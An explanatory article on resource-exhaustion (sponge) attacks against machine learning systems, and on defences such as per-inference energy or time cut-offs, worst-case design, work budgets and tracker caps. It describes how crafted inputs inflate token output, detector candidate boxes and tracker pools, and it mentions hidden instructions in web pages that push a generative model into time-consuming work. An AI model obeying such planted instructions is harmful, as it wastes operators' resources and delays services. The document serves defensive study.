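# Energy Cut-offs and Worst-Case Design as Defences Against Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Machine Learning

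## How an input can drain energy or delay a decision

A resource-exhaustion attack makes a system use so much energy, time or computation that it stops serving its purpose. An attacker may be able to do this to a machine learning system just by supplying an input that takes far more of these resources to process than an ordinary one, without breaking in or causing a wrong answer. Security engineers call this an attack on availability, to distinguish it from attacks that expose secrets (confidentiality) or corrupt answers (integrity).

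Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Sponge Examples*, described what they believed to be the first such attack on the machine learning component itself. They defined a sponge example as an input crafted to maximise the energy or time a model uses to process it. They proposed two defences. One is to stop any inference (one run of a trained model on one input) that exceeds a limit based on normal use. The other is to design time-critical systems for their worst case, with a fallback for when the main result is late. How well either defence works depends on where the extra energy or time is used and what kind of harm that does.

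### Sources of variable cost

Many neural networks perform the same arithmetic on every input of a given size. When designers instead let the amount of work depend on what the input contains, they usually do so to save energy or time in the average case. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) traces most attacks to a common pattern, in which some stage inside the system receives more items than an ordinary input of the same size would produce, and that stage uses more energy or time as the number of items rises.

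In language models the items are tokens, the words or word fragments that software splits text into before the model processes it. A familiar word is usually one token, while an unfamiliar word is split into several. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of "Athazagoraphobia", which has 16 letters and splits into four tokens. With one letter mistyped, it still has 16 letters but splits into seven tokens.

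An output token takes far more energy than an input token. A model can process a whole prompt in parallel, but it needs a separate pass through the network for each token of its answer, and it continues until it produces an end marker or reaches a limit. In *The Cost of Context*, Ruf and Detyniecki (2026) measured two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip. One output token took roughly 750 to 850 times the energy of one input token on an optimised server, and about 150 to 230 times on an unoptimised one. They ran requests one at a time, which probably made the gap larger than it would be on a busy server.

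Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, express the energy of a request as

E(N) = E_fixed + N × E_step

where N is the number of output tokens, E_fixed covers the prompt and the setting-up, and E_step is the energy of one more generation step. They ran a model of about 1 billion parameters on batches of 16 requests, each with a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. Going from 10 to 512 output tokens raised the energy of the batch from 1.19 to 5.93 kilojoules. Those figures imply about 9.4 joules per step and a fixed cost of about 1.1 kilojoules, so an answer 51 times as long cost only five times as much. With shorter prompts the fixed part would shrink, and energy would follow output length more closely.

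A long answer is weak evidence of an attack, because some models generate unnecessary tokens even on ordinary tasks. *Towards Green AI* (2026), a study of models that write software, found this in three of the ten models it covered.

Image classifiers return a fixed-size answer, so when the energy or time they use varies between inputs, the cause is often the number of zeros in their intermediate values. Many networks pass each intermediate value through a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and some specialised chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. An input that produces fewer zeros reduces that saving, an effect that *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) examines in detail. Gu and colleagues point out that the usual software for graphics processors (GPUs) does not skip scattered zeros. This source of variation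 therefore exists only on particular hardware.

Some networks have early exits, intermediate points at which the network returns its answer if its confidence is already high enough. An input that keeps confidence low runs through every layer, which takes longer. The difference grows when engineers split the network between a small device and a remote server. Gu and colleagues describe one such set-up in which an attack called DeepSloth pushed 96% of inputs on to the server for one image collection and 99.97% for another. The average response time rose from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds for the first collection and from 7.4 to about 11 milliseconds for the second.

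Object detectors have a different weak point, non-maximum suppression (NMS), the step that removes duplicates from the many overlapping boxes a detector typically proposes for each object. NMS compares boxes with one another, so in common implementations the computation grows roughly with the square of the number of candidate boxes. A picture that triggers thousands of false candidates slows this step but not the rest of the detector. Groundswell, another attack in Gu and colleagues' survey, raised the number of candidates about 188-fold, from 101 to about 19,000, and total processing time 2.7-fold, from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds.

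In video, the amount of processing a frame needs also depends on earlier frames. A tracking program maintains a tracker pool, the set of objects it carries from one frame to the next, and matches new detections against it. With M objects in the pool and N new detections, the program typically makes M × N comparisons. False objects can stay in the pool for many frames after the one that created them, so an attacker can overload the tracker gradually.

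All these examples involve an input that drains energy or delays a decision. An attacker who can influence training doesn't need such an input. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022), Cinà, Demontis and colleagues showed this by producing a model that uses more energy on everything it processes.

### Power, time and heat

Energy is power multiplied by time. Shumailov and colleagues split power into two parts:

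E = (P_static + P_dynamic) × t

A circuit draws static power whenever it is switched on. When it does work, it also draws dynamic power equal to α × C × V² × f, where α is the share of the circuit that is active, C its capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock frequency. An input that drains energy raises α, the running time t, or both.

On a heavily loaded chip, most of the increase in energy comes from a longer running time, t. Ruf and Detyniecki found that power levelled off at around 280 to 310 watts once prompts passed about 16,000 tokens, after which energy rose because the chip ran for longer. A device that draws little power can still use nearly as much energy if it is slow. In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) ran the same small language model on a laptop GPU drawing 34 watts and on a small computer with an accelerator drawing under 2 watts. The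 small computer was 19 times slower, so it used 271 millijoules per token, compared with 297 on the laptop. They caution that this comparison is only approximate because the two readings cover different parts of the hardware.

Heat complicates the formula. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models on phones, notes that leakage current, which makes up static power, increases with temperature. A hot chip also throttles, lowering its clock frequency, and often its voltage, until it cools. Throttling cuts power but lengthens the run, so it can either raise or lower the total energy used.

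An imaginary chip that draws 2 watts of static power and 8 watts of dynamic power uses 100 joules on a 10-second task. Halving the frequency halves the dynamic power but doubles the time, so the task uses (2 + 4) × 20 = 120 joules. If the voltage also drops by a fifth, dynamic power falls to about 2.6 watts and the task uses about 91 joules, less than the original 100.

Measurements of how throttling affects energy use are also mixed. Shumailov and colleagues saw a net increase in energy when their hardware throttled. Tummalapalli and colleagues tested a Samsung phone that used an average of 143 millijoules per token after it had slowed down, compared with 146 over the whole session, though these figures come from the phone's own battery gauge, which is coarse.

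The effect on speed is much clearer. An iPhone in the same tests lost 41.5% of its peak speed over 20 consecutive answers. Lu, Wang and Liu (*ThermE*, 2026) ran a language model continuously on an NVIDIA Jetson board, a compact computer for robots and vehicles, in a chamber at 48°C. The board first cut its GPU frequency after 22 minutes. From the 45th minute on, the wait for the first token reached 2.43 times its reference level. A series of computationally heavy inputs can therefore leave the hardware hot enough to slow its responses to ordinary inputs that arrive later.

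### What the sponge-example study measured

Shumailov and colleagues released their paper in June 2020 and revised it in May 2021, so its models and chips are from an earlier generation. They considered attackers with three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the model's structure and parameters. An interactive black-box attacker knows neither, but can query the system without limit and measure its response time or energy use. A blind attacker cannot measure either, and must reuse inputs that took a lot of time or energy to process on another system.

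The usual measure of an attack's strength is its amplification factor, the energy or running time an attack input uses divided by that of a comparable ordinary input. White-box attacks made three translation models use 26 to 31 times the energy and 23 to 26 times the running time on a GPU. A fourth model, which translates English into French, used only 4.3 times the energy. Results on language-understanding tests were just as uneven. Energy use reached 27 times the ordinary level on one test but stayed between 1.1 and 2.2 times on two others. Later papers, including *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), quote a factor of about 30 for this study, which fairly describes its strongest results on language models but overstates the rest.

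The attack was much weaker when the attacker had no knowledge of the target model. When Shumailov and colleagues took inputs that made one translation model use a lot of energy and time and tested them on other translation models without knowledge of those models, the inputs multiplied energy use and time by only 1.6 to 3.3.

On image classifiers, the attack raised energy use by only 1 to 3%. The researchers obtained this figure from a simulated chip that skips zeros, because the differences were too small to read reliably on a GPU. In their data, ResNet-18, a standard classifier, already used 87% as much energy on ordinary images as it would have on a chip that skipped nothing, so an input with no zeros anywhere could add at most about 15%. Gu and colleagues cite a later study that found increases of no more than about 3% on the classifiers it tested and could not reproduce the original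 vision results.

In the best-known result, Shumailov and colleagues used an interactive black-box attack to slow Microsoft's Azure translator from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds, a factor of 6,000, with inputs of just 50 characters. Some of the translations ran to thousands of characters. The team reported the problem to Microsoft but could not measure the service's energy use. Gu and colleagues warn that a large ratio may reflect a tiny baseline more than a large practical effect, and the baseline here was only 1 millisecond. Six seconds is still a long time to translate 50 characters, especially for a machine that has to act on the result.

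### Drained batteries and missed deadlines

An input that makes a model use more energy usually also makes it take longer, but the extra energy and the delay do harm in different ways. A battery drains according to the total energy used over hours or days, whether that energy went into one very large inference or a thousand that each used slightly more than normal.

The iPhone in Tummalapalli and colleagues' tests used 5% of its charge on 20 long answers, or 0.25% each, so a full charge would last for about 400. A single answer that used 30 times as much energy would take 7.5% of the charge. The owner might notice, but the phone would go on working. Emptying the battery takes repetition, and the individual runs can be unremarkable. If every answer used 50% more energy, a charge would last for about 267 answers instead of 400. *Energy-Latency Attacks*, another survey (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche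 and colleagues, 2025), also notes that increases that look negligible in the short term accumulate.

A deadline works the other way round. It concerns one result, and energy hardly enters into it. Engineers grade deadlines by what a miss costs:

- **Hard:** a single late result counts as a failure of the system. *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems* (2026) puts this formally, as a requirement that every job of every task the system has admitted finish on time.
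- **Firm:** a late result is worthless, but the system can survive an occasional miss. A video player that drops a frame is an example.
- **Soft:** a late result keeps some of its value, and designers aim for a high share of results on time.

*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) places autonomous vehicles and satellite systems in the hard category, and chatbots and recommendation systems in the soft one. The category depends on how a model is used, since the same detector could be used in a car's braking system or a photo album.

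Slack is the time left before the deadline when a computation finishes, and it is negative when the result is late. Worst-case execution time (WCET) is an upper bound on running time for every permitted input and hardware state. The timeline below shows both for an imaginary camera system that needs each frame's result within 33 milliseconds.

| Time after the frame arrives | Event | Slack |
|---|---|---|
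| 0 ms | The detector starts | |
| 20 ms | An ordinary frame finishes | 13 ms |
| 33 ms | The deadline passes | 0 ms |
| 45 ms | A costly frame finishes: a deadline miss | −12 ms |
| 50 ms | WCET: every permitted frame has finished | −17 ms |

This system processes ordinary frames well within its deadline, but any amplification factor above 1.65 (33 ms divided by 20 ms) makes it late, and the slow frame in the table has a factor of 2.25. With a one-second deadline, the same system could absorb a factor of 50. A model's amplification factor is therefore a poor guide to the danger unless it is compared with the slack before the deadline. At 10 watts, the extra 25 milliseconds use a quarter of a joule, which is trivial.

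WCET is also harder to establish than the table suggests. Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues write in *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem* that developing hard real-time systems requires such bounds, but that caches, pipelines and speculative execution (work a processor starts before determining whether the program needs it) make them difficult to determine. Timing many frames gives the longest time observed, which may be much shorter than the longest time possible.

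### Why limiting requests is not enough

Online services commonly limit how many requests a user may send per minute, but they don't thereby limit the computation time each request takes. The load on the service is the product of the two. Suppose a service allows 60 requests a minute and an ordinary request takes 10 milliseconds of computation. A user who sends 60 ordinary requests a minute occupies the machine for 0.6 seconds of that minute. At an amplification factor of 30, the same number of requests occupies it for 18 seconds.

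Limits on request size have the same weakness. Gu and colleagues observe that one well-formed input of ordinary size can pass both kinds of filter. They compare the problem to older attacks on conventional software, in which a short piece of text makes a search routine run for an extremely long time.

Rate limits have some value against sponge examples, because an attacker without inside knowledge has to search by trial for inputs that use a lot of energy or time. Shumailov and colleagues made around 200,000 queries in their work on the Azure translator. At 60 requests a minute, that would take a little over two days, which would hardly stop an attacker. A blind attacker skips the search, and where the harm is a missed deadline, a single request may be enough.

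## The case for stopping any inference that exceeds a set limit

The first defence that Shumailov and colleagues proposed limits the energy or time that each inference can use, which a limit on requests per minute does not do. Before deploying a model, its owner runs ordinary inputs through it and records how much time or energy each one takes. The owner then uses those records to set a cut-off threshold. If a run exceeds the threshold, the system stops it and returns an error message.

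The idea came from a wide gap in the researchers' measurements. One English-to-German translation model used an average of 28.4 joules on ordinary inputs and 874.9 joules on sponge examples of the same size, which leaves a lot of room for a limit between the two. They wrote that a cut-off would "often be sufficient" against an attacker who wants to drain a battery. For real-time systems such as a self-driving car's vision, they instead proposed their second defence, worst-case design. A stopped run produces no answer, so cutting off a slow camera frame at its deadline still leaves the system without a result for that frame.

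The proposal is a few sentences long. It does not specify a threshold, and the paper does not report testing the defence. Most of the difficulty is in details that the engineer has to work out.

### A limit does not have to recognise an attack

Many other defences depend on identifying hostile inputs. Gu and colleagues argue that a limit has an advantage because it does not, so an attacker has no classifier to fool. A detector becomes less reliable as attackers learn which features it uses. A limit also stops legitimate runs that exceed it, but how many it stops depends on where the operator sets it, regardless of the attacker's effort. Gu and colleagues cite ReasoningBomb, an attack on reasoning models that got past three detectors in more than 98% of cases. They add that this is a reason to doubt those three detectors, and that future ones may do better.

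In the attack on Microsoft's Azure translator, the translator assigned confidence scores above 0.9 to its answers to the sponge examples, so a filter for low confidence would have let them through. A half-second limit would have stopped the six-second runs whatever the text looked like.

A limit also works no matter how the attacker increases resource use. Gu and colleagues give the example of an attacker who alters a model's stored parameters so that it no longer produces its end marker. The model still stops when it reaches a limit that the surrounding software enforces.

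Inputs can waste energy even when there is no attacker. Shumailov and colleagues found that random strings of characters made their translation models use 1.4 to 2.8 times the ordinary energy. On the longest inputs in one language-understanding test, random text used 13.5 times as much. They suggested that a limit could also prevent this kind of accidental waste.

All of this holds only for the quantity that the system measures and limits, so the choice of quantity matters a great deal.

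### What to measure

Joules are the obvious unit for a limit meant to protect a battery, but the energy of a single short run is hard to measure. Shumailov and colleagues used the energy counters built into an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU. Earlier evaluations had found both fairly accurate, but the Intel counter was reliable only if software did not read it too often, and the NVIDIA counter was occasionally unstable at high sampling rates or when power swung between high and low. A cut-off needs frequent readings to detect a run that uses too much energy in time to stop it.

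Energy measurement tools may not register very small runs. In *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (2025), some of the plotted energy values are zero because the tool used, CodeCarbon, could not detect such small amounts. This happened mostly with heavily pruned models, which had many components removed to save energy.

Elapsed time is easier to measure, but it follows energy only loosely. In one of Shumailov and colleagues' tests, which asks a model whether sentences are grammatical, the shortest sponge examples used 11% more energy than ordinary inputs but took 8% less time. The longest used 2.06 times the energy in 1.27 times the time. A time limit can therefore allow more extra energy use than the running time suggests. However, runs this short are hard to measure precisely, and the pattern did not hold in every test. When the researchers ran sponge examples from one translation model on an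 English-to-French model, GPU time rose by a factor of 3.27 and energy by a factor of 2.81.

Inference time also depends on the machine. In *Overload*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) attacked an object detector by flooding its non-maximum suppression (NMS) step with false candidates, then repeated the test on four devices.

| Device | Average time per ordinary image | Average time per attack image |
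|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Jetson (small on-board computer) | 23 ms | 230 ms |
| NVIDIA 1080 Ti (older desktop GPU) | 11 ms | 62 ms |
| NVIDIA A10 (data-centre GPU) | 14 ms | 52 ms |
| NVIDIA A100 (data-centre GPU) | 16 ms | 54 ms |

A 60-millisecond limit would work well on the Jetson, but either data-centre chip would finish processing an average attack image before reaching it. Chen and colleagues conclude that operators have to reset a time limit for each kind of hardware.

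A single limit may not suit even servers with similar configurations. Shumailov and colleagues reported that, in some cases, energy and time varied by up to a factor of ten between two such servers. Suppose an ordinary run uses 10 joules on one server and 100 joules on the other. A 40-joule limit suited to the first would stop ordinary runs on the second, while a 400-joule limit suited to the second would let an attacker use 40 times the ordinary amount on the first. An operator with a large fleet would have to profile each machine, or at least check a sample of them.

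Heat also changes how long an inference takes on a single machine. A time limit calibrated on a cool board could start to refuse ordinary requests once the board heats up and throttles. An attacker might cause this by sending enough heavy inputs to heat the chip, and the limit would then block other users' requests. Shumailov and colleagues pushed GPUs past the temperature at which they slow down, and sometimes crashed the GPU drivers.

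These problems are a reason to count tokens or arithmetic operations instead, since those counts don't change with the weather. The operator then has to work out separately how many joules each token or operation uses.

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a model's ordinary runs use 10 joules on average, and one run in a thousand uses more than 40 joules. An attack input would need 300 joules to finish, or 30 times the average. A cut-off at 40 joules, the 99.9th percentile of ordinary runs, would limit the attack to 4 times the average, but it would also stop one ordinary run in a thousand.

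The table shows what happens at other thresholds, assuming that the energy use of ordinary runs follows a log-normal distribution, in which most runs use little energy and a long tail of runs uses much more.

| Cut-off threshold | Most an attack run can use, relative to the ordinary average | Share of ordinary runs refused |
|---|---|---|
| 20 J | 2 times | about 1 in 20 |
| 28 J | 2.8 times | about 1 in 100 |
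| 40 J | 4 times | 1 in 1,000 |
| 54 J | 5.4 times | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 J | 10 times | fewer than 1 in a million |
| No limit | 30 times | none |

Raising the threshold from 40 to 54 joules allows the attacker another 14 joules per run but cuts false refusals by a factor of ten. If the threshold is lowered to 20 joules instead, the attacker loses 20 joules per run, but about fifty times as many ordinary runs are refused. When attack runs use far more energy than ordinary ones, a loose limit provides most of the protection with very little inconvenience.

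The same figures partly support the claim about batteries. On the iPhone that Tummalapalli and colleagues tested, a limit of four times the normal energy use would reduce the charge lost to an attack that raises energy use 30-fold from 7.5% to 1%, though the attacker could still send more requests.

Whether the refusals are worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a service with the 40-joule limit receives a million ordinary requests and 100 attacks a day. It sends about 1,100 error messages, 1,000 of them to ordinary users. Stopping the attacks saves 26 kilojoules, about 0.26% of the 10 megajoules that the ordinary requests would use. With 100,000 attacks a day, the saving would be 26 megajoules, more than all the ordinary requests use. An operator who rarely faces attacks has good reason to choose a very high threshold, which would still cut off the worst runs.

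False refusals fall on users whose legitimate requests are unusually long or hard, and the same person may be refused repeatedly. Profiling inputs by size can reduce the problem. The Azure translator accepted up to 10,000 characters per request, while the attack inputs had only 50. An ordinary 50-character input took 1 millisecond, so if translation time were proportional to length, a 10,000-character text would take 200 milliseconds. A single limit for all requests would have to allow the full 200 milliseconds, and a 50-character attack input could then run for 200 times its ordinary time before being stopped. A separate limit for short texts could be much tighter.

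The slowest runs are also hard to profile because they are rare. Chen and colleagues timed 1,000 images, and only about one image in a sample of that size will lie above the 99.9th percentile. An engineer who wants 100 such examples needs about 100,000 inputs, and must repeat the measurements when users start sending different material.

Profiling also assumes that no one has tampered with the model's training. After an attack such as the sponge poisoning that Cinà and colleagues demonstrated, the owner would record the inflated energy use as normal and set the limit too high.

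### Stopping a run

Stopping a run does not recover the energy it has already used. In the example, every attack run still uses 40 joules, and an ordinary user whose run exceeds the limit uses 40 joules of battery and gets no answer. If an app automatically retries three times after the first error, the same input uses 160 joules, over half of what the attack would have used with no limit. The error message should therefore tell the app not to retry.

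A run can also overshoot its limit by as much energy as the device uses between two checks. A device that draws 10 watts and checks once a second may use 50 joules before it enforces a 40-joule limit. At 100 watts, it would have to check ten times a second to keep the overshoot to 10 joules, but counters are unreliable when software reads them too often.

A language model is easy to interrupt because it produces one token at a time, so the software can check the limit after each token and stop. Gu and colleagues note that a camera and object detector have no equivalent stopping point. Once a program has sent a job to a GPU, it usually cannot cancel it partway through, and a timer on the main processor may report an error to the caller while the GPU keeps drawing power. In that case the limit shortens the user's wait without saving much energy.

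Time limits also cause problems when a detector processes images in batches. Chen and colleagues describe detectors that check the time only after finishing an image. If the time has run out, the detector skips the remaining images in the batch, and the next batch cannot start until the current one is over. Gu and colleagues report that Ultralytics, a software package for object detection, skips the rest of a batch in this way. One slow image can therefore cause the system to discard ordinary images in the same batch, and an attacker could exploit this. Processing images one at a time avoids the loss but may be slower.

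The designer also has to decide what the caller receives when an inference is stopped. Shumailov and colleagues suggested an error message, which is simple and at least doesn't present an incomplete answer as complete. A partial translation may be more useful than none, as long as the user can see that the rest is missing, but a partial list of obstacles is more dangerous because the program that receives it may treat it as complete. Any visible response also gives attackers information. Gu and colleagues point out that users can observe where a cap lies, and an attacker can then look for inputs that stay just below it.

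### When ordinary and attack costs are close

A cut-off can save only the energy that an attack would have used beyond the threshold. The next table applies a limit of four times the ordinary average to Shumailov and colleagues' GPU measurements of language models.

| Task | Ordinary input | Sponge example | Limit | Energy saved per attack run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-to-German translation | 28.4 J | 874.9 J | 113.6 J | 87% |
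| Pronoun test, longest inputs | 6.0 J | 159.9 J | 24.0 J | 85% |
| English-to-French translation | 9.5 J | 41.0 J | 38.0 J | 7% |
| Grammar test, longest inputs | 3.4 J | 7.0 J | 13.5 J | none |

The same rule works very well for the German translation model and almost not at all for the French one, although the two do similar jobs. A tighter limit would save more energy on the French model but would also cut off more ordinary text. On the grammar test, the attack is much weaker, so there is less waste to prevent, but it never comes near the limit. An attacker could still double the energy of each run without being stopped.

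Image classifiers benefit least from a cut-off. On the simulated chip, ResNet-18 used 51.7 millijoules on an average ordinary image and 53.4 on the strongest attack images. Stopping every attack run at the ordinary average would save only 3% of the energy those runs used. It would also cut off many runs on ordinary images, because energy use depends on the subject. Images of greenhouses and howler monkeys were among those that used the most. For ResNet models in general, the researchers had trouble making attack images that used more energy than every ordinary one, so no threshold could have separated the two groups cleanly.

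On real hardware, energy readings are too noisy to separate sponge examples from ordinary images in a single run, which is all a cut-off can use. Shumailov and colleagues could not evaluate GPU energy readings for MobileNet, a classifier designed for phones, because the readings had a standard deviation of more than 15%. On an ordinary processor, sponge examples used 1.5% more energy. Detecting that difference took about 100 measurements of each kind of image once the temperature had settled, and around three times as many when it had not.

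Object detectors suit the defence much better, at least in principle. On a Jetson NX board, the slowest of Chen and colleagues' 1,000 ordinary images took 16.9 milliseconds and the fastest attack image took 18.7. Half of the attack images took more than 217 milliseconds. A limit of 18 milliseconds would have stopped every attack image in that test and no ordinary ones. However, the same detector averaged 23 milliseconds per ordinary image when the researchers ran it as part of a processing pipeline, so the same limit would have stopped typical ordinary images there. The profile used to set a limit has to cover the same steps, on the same hardware, that the limit will apply to.

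### What official guidance recommends

Official guidance lists the threat but leaves most of these decisions to the operator. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classes "energy-latency attacks" as attacks on availability in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. It notes that an attacker needs only the ability to query the model. For predictive systems such as classifiers, however, NIST defines these attacks briefly and gives no separate set of mitigations for them. It organises its discussion of mitigations around three other kinds of attack: evasion (causing wrong answers), poisoning (corrupting the training) and breaches of privacy.

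For generative systems, NIST describes a related attack in which someone hides an instruction in a web page or document that the model will read, telling it to carry out a time-consuming task before it answers the user. NIST's voluntary guidelines suggest mitigating hidden instructions with special training, detection and filtering, and advise designers to assume that some attacks will succeed. For users who attack a model directly, NIST suggests restricting the total number of queries each user may send. This is the closest it comes to a resource limit, but it does not limit the resources a single query can use.

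NIST (2026) was also working on a Cyber AI Profile to help organisations manage the cybersecurity risks of AI. In April 2026, it was still analysing the more than 1,400 comments it had received on a preliminary draft.

The advice in OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* is closer to the original proposal. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. The entry is part of its list of ten major risks for applications built on language models, and its references include the sponge-example paper. The risk includes slow or unavailable services and "denial of wallet", in which an attacker runs up the bill of a company that pays for computation by use.

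OWASP recommends two measures similar to a cut-off, which are timeouts for resource-intensive operations and active management of resources so that no single user or request takes too much. It also recommends limits on input size, requests per user and the total number of actions, along with monitoring for unusual consumption. Designers are advised to let a system under heavy load keep some functions running instead of failing completely. The OWASP entry gives neither thresholds nor a method for choosing them, so an operator who follows it still has to do the profiling that Shumailov and colleagues proposed. It also covers only language models, which leaves out the cameras and sensors where inference is hardest to interrupt.

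## The case for limiting the work instead of the energy

A limit in joules or milliseconds relies on a measurement that changes with the chip, its temperature and whatever else is running. Gu and colleagues argue for limiting the work itself. Their "work budget" caps the number of items that can enter any stage where more items require more computation. The items are candidate boxes in an object detector, tracked objects in a tracker and tokens in a language model.

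Software can count units of work exactly, whatever the state of the hardware. For this reason, the defence for object trackers in *TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses only counts and ratios.

Software can also apply a limit on the count before the heavy computation begins, whereas a timer stops the computation only after the allotted time has been used. For example, software can count the candidate boxes before non-maximum suppression (NMS) starts and drop the excess, so that NMS never processes them.

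The operator still has to determine how much energy and time the permitted work takes on a particular device. An operator with a deadline has to time the largest permitted workload under the worst conditions the system will face.

Work budgets also do little for image classifiers, because their energy use varies with the number of zeros a chip can skip, and there are no excess items to reject.

### Limits before and after an expensive step

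Non-maximum suppression (NMS) shows why the position of a limit matters. In its usual form, NMS sorts the candidate boxes by confidence, keeps the top one and discards every box that overlaps heavily with it. It then repeats the process with the next remaining box.

Gu and colleagues distinguish admission caps, which limit how many items enter a stage and so bound that stage's work, from emission caps, which limit how many results leave it and so bound the work of the next stage.

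The Ultralytics detection software sets limits both before and after NMS. It removes low-confidence candidates, sorts the rest and passes at most 30,000 of them to NMS. After NMS, it keeps at most 300 detections by default. Only the first limit restricts how much work NMS does, even though the second is much lower.

With n candidates there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs to compare. The table shows different limits applied to the roughly 19,000 candidates that the Groundswell attack produced.

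| Limit | Most comparisons NMS could make |
|---|---|
| None | about 180 million |
| 300 results, applied after NMS finishes | about 180 million |
| 300 results, with NMS stopping at the 300th | about 5.7 million |
| 1,000 candidates admitted to NMS | about 500,000 |

Capping the number of boxes NMS outputs reduces its computation only if the algorithm stops once it reaches the cap. In that case, it compares each of the 300 boxes it keeps with at most 19,000 others. Gu and colleagues note that Ultralytics' NMS routine finds all the surviving boxes before discarding the extras. The EVADE evaluation, which lowered the cap from 300 to 10, therefore measured how many boxes NMS output, not how long NMS took.

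These are upper bounds on comparisons, and running time changes much less. A GPU makes many comparisons at once, and the rest of the detector takes the same time however many candidates there are, so even the huge number of candidates in Groundswell less than tripled the total processing time.

An admission cap can also remove real objects. The program normally admits the most confident candidates first, so an attacker who creates very confident false boxes could push the real ones out. The detector would then run on time but give worse answers. An attack can also do this damage without a cap. In the configuration that slowed the detector most, Groundswell left it finding only 18% of the objects it had originally detected.

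Gu and colleagues found no study that measured NMS time under attack at different admission caps. The best evidence that such caps work comes from the next stage, the tracker.

### How false objects fill a tracker

Limiting the detections that leave NMS partly protects the tracker, because fewer new objects arrive with each frame, but it does not limit the objects the tracker already stores. For example, when a pedestrian walks behind a van, the tracker keeps that person in its pool for a set number of frames, R, in case they reappear.

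In *SlowTrack*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) designed an attack that exploits this memory. It divides the picture into regions and makes false boxes appear in one of them for as many consecutive frames as the tracker needs to accept a new object. The boxes then move to a second region, where they match no existing track, so the tracker creates a new set of tracks while still keeping the first. Shortly before the first set would expire, the false boxes return to their original region for one frame, and the tracker keeps that set for longer.

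If the detector can report at most D objects per frame, the pool can approach R × D tracks. The tracker compares each track with up to D new detections, which makes up to R × D² pairs per frame. With R = 30 and D = 500, that is 15,000 tracks and 7.5 million pairs. Without the accumulated tracks, matching 500 detections against 500 tracks would make only 250,000 pairs, so the attack increases the number of pairs thirtyfold while staying within the limit of 500 detections.

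A tracker can miss its deadlines long before the pool reaches that size. With SORT, a widely used tracker, SlowTrack raised the average time for detection and tracking on one desktop GPU from about 21 milliseconds to 1,082. Overload, the attack on NMS by Chen and colleagues, raised it to 411 milliseconds on the same set-up. Ma and colleagues also tried making the detector stricter by raising its confidence threshold from 0.2 to 0.4. This reduced the growth in tracks from about 92 times the ordinary number to 68 times, which is still far too many.

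They then fed delays based on their measurements into Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, running in a driving simulator. In one scenario another vehicle changed lanes, and in the other the car approached a junction with a stop sign. The table combines both scenarios, with 20 runs for each tracker and attack. Phantom Sponges is another attack on NMS.

| Tracker | Crashes with Phantom Sponges | Crashes with Overload | Crashes with SlowTrack |
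|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 15% | 35% | 95% |
| FairMOT | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| ByteTrack | 0% | 40% | 85% |
| BoT-SORT | 45% | 50% | 100% |
| All four | 20% | 41% | 95% |

The car never crashed without an attack. The difference between the attacks is large enough to be convincing even with so few runs, but the absolute rates are weaker evidence about real roads. *SlowTrack* gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector, added the delays to the simulation instead of running the attack live inside it, and left open whether the attack would work in the physical world. A later attack, *SlowPerception* (2024), projected its patterns on to real driving scenes and caused an average delay of 2.5 seconds, with an average of 1,918 tracks in the pool.

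Replacing the detector doesn't remove the problem either, since an attack called TrackFlood overloads trackers behind detectors that have no NMS step.

### TrackShield

The obvious remedy is to cap the number of tracks in the pool. According to Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, SlowPerception suggested this but did not test it, and a fixed cap could discard real objects in a crowded scene. TrackShield instead limits how many tracks take part in matching, and deletes tracks only when the pool behaves abnormally.

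The matching limits are always on. ByteTrack, the tracker in the main tests, matches tracks to detections in three rounds per frame, and TrackShield caps the number of each before every round. The researchers set the caps at the 99th percentile of what ordinary frames had needed, plus a margin of 1%. For the main test video, this allowed 24 tracks and 20 detections in the first round, 4 and 19 in the second, and 2 and 4 in the third:

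24 × 20 + 4 × 19 + 2 × 4 = 564 pairs per frame

No input can make the tracker match more pairs than the caps allow. But the researchers calibrated the caps on clean frames from the same video they later attacked, whereas an operator would have to choose caps for streets the camera has not yet filmed.

The second part of TrackShield detects anomalies by comparing six quantities, including the size of the pool, its growth and the share of tracks that find a match, with their recent normal levels. When a frame looks unusual, it admits at most 15 new tracks. When three of the last five frames look unusual, it also starts deleting tracks that show at least two of three warning signs: an age of less than three frames, fewer than two matches, and a confidence below 0.3. Every new track shows the first two signs, so during this pruning the tracker deletes all new tracks, including those of real objects.

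The researchers ran the system on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin board, with at most 500 detections per frame and R = 30.

| Condition | Average tracks in pool | Average tracking time | Frames over 50 ms in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary video, no defence | 20.5 | 3.27 ms | 0% |
| Ordinary video, full TrackShield | 20.5 | 4.35 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 1,677.7 | 139.90 ms | 100% |
| Attack, anomaly responses only | 365.0 | 44.18 ms | 100% |
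| Attack, permanent caps only | 489.7 | 12.62 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, full TrackShield | 1.8 | 6.27 ms | 0.7% |

The permanent caps on their own removed 91% of the tracking time, yet four frames in five still missed the 50-millisecond deadline. The caps kept surplus tracks out of the matching but did not delete them, and in this version of ByteTrack most of those tracks could never expire. The program still had to predict where each one would move and sort them all. The number of tracks grew steadily throughout the measurements, so a longer attack would probably have made the delays worse.

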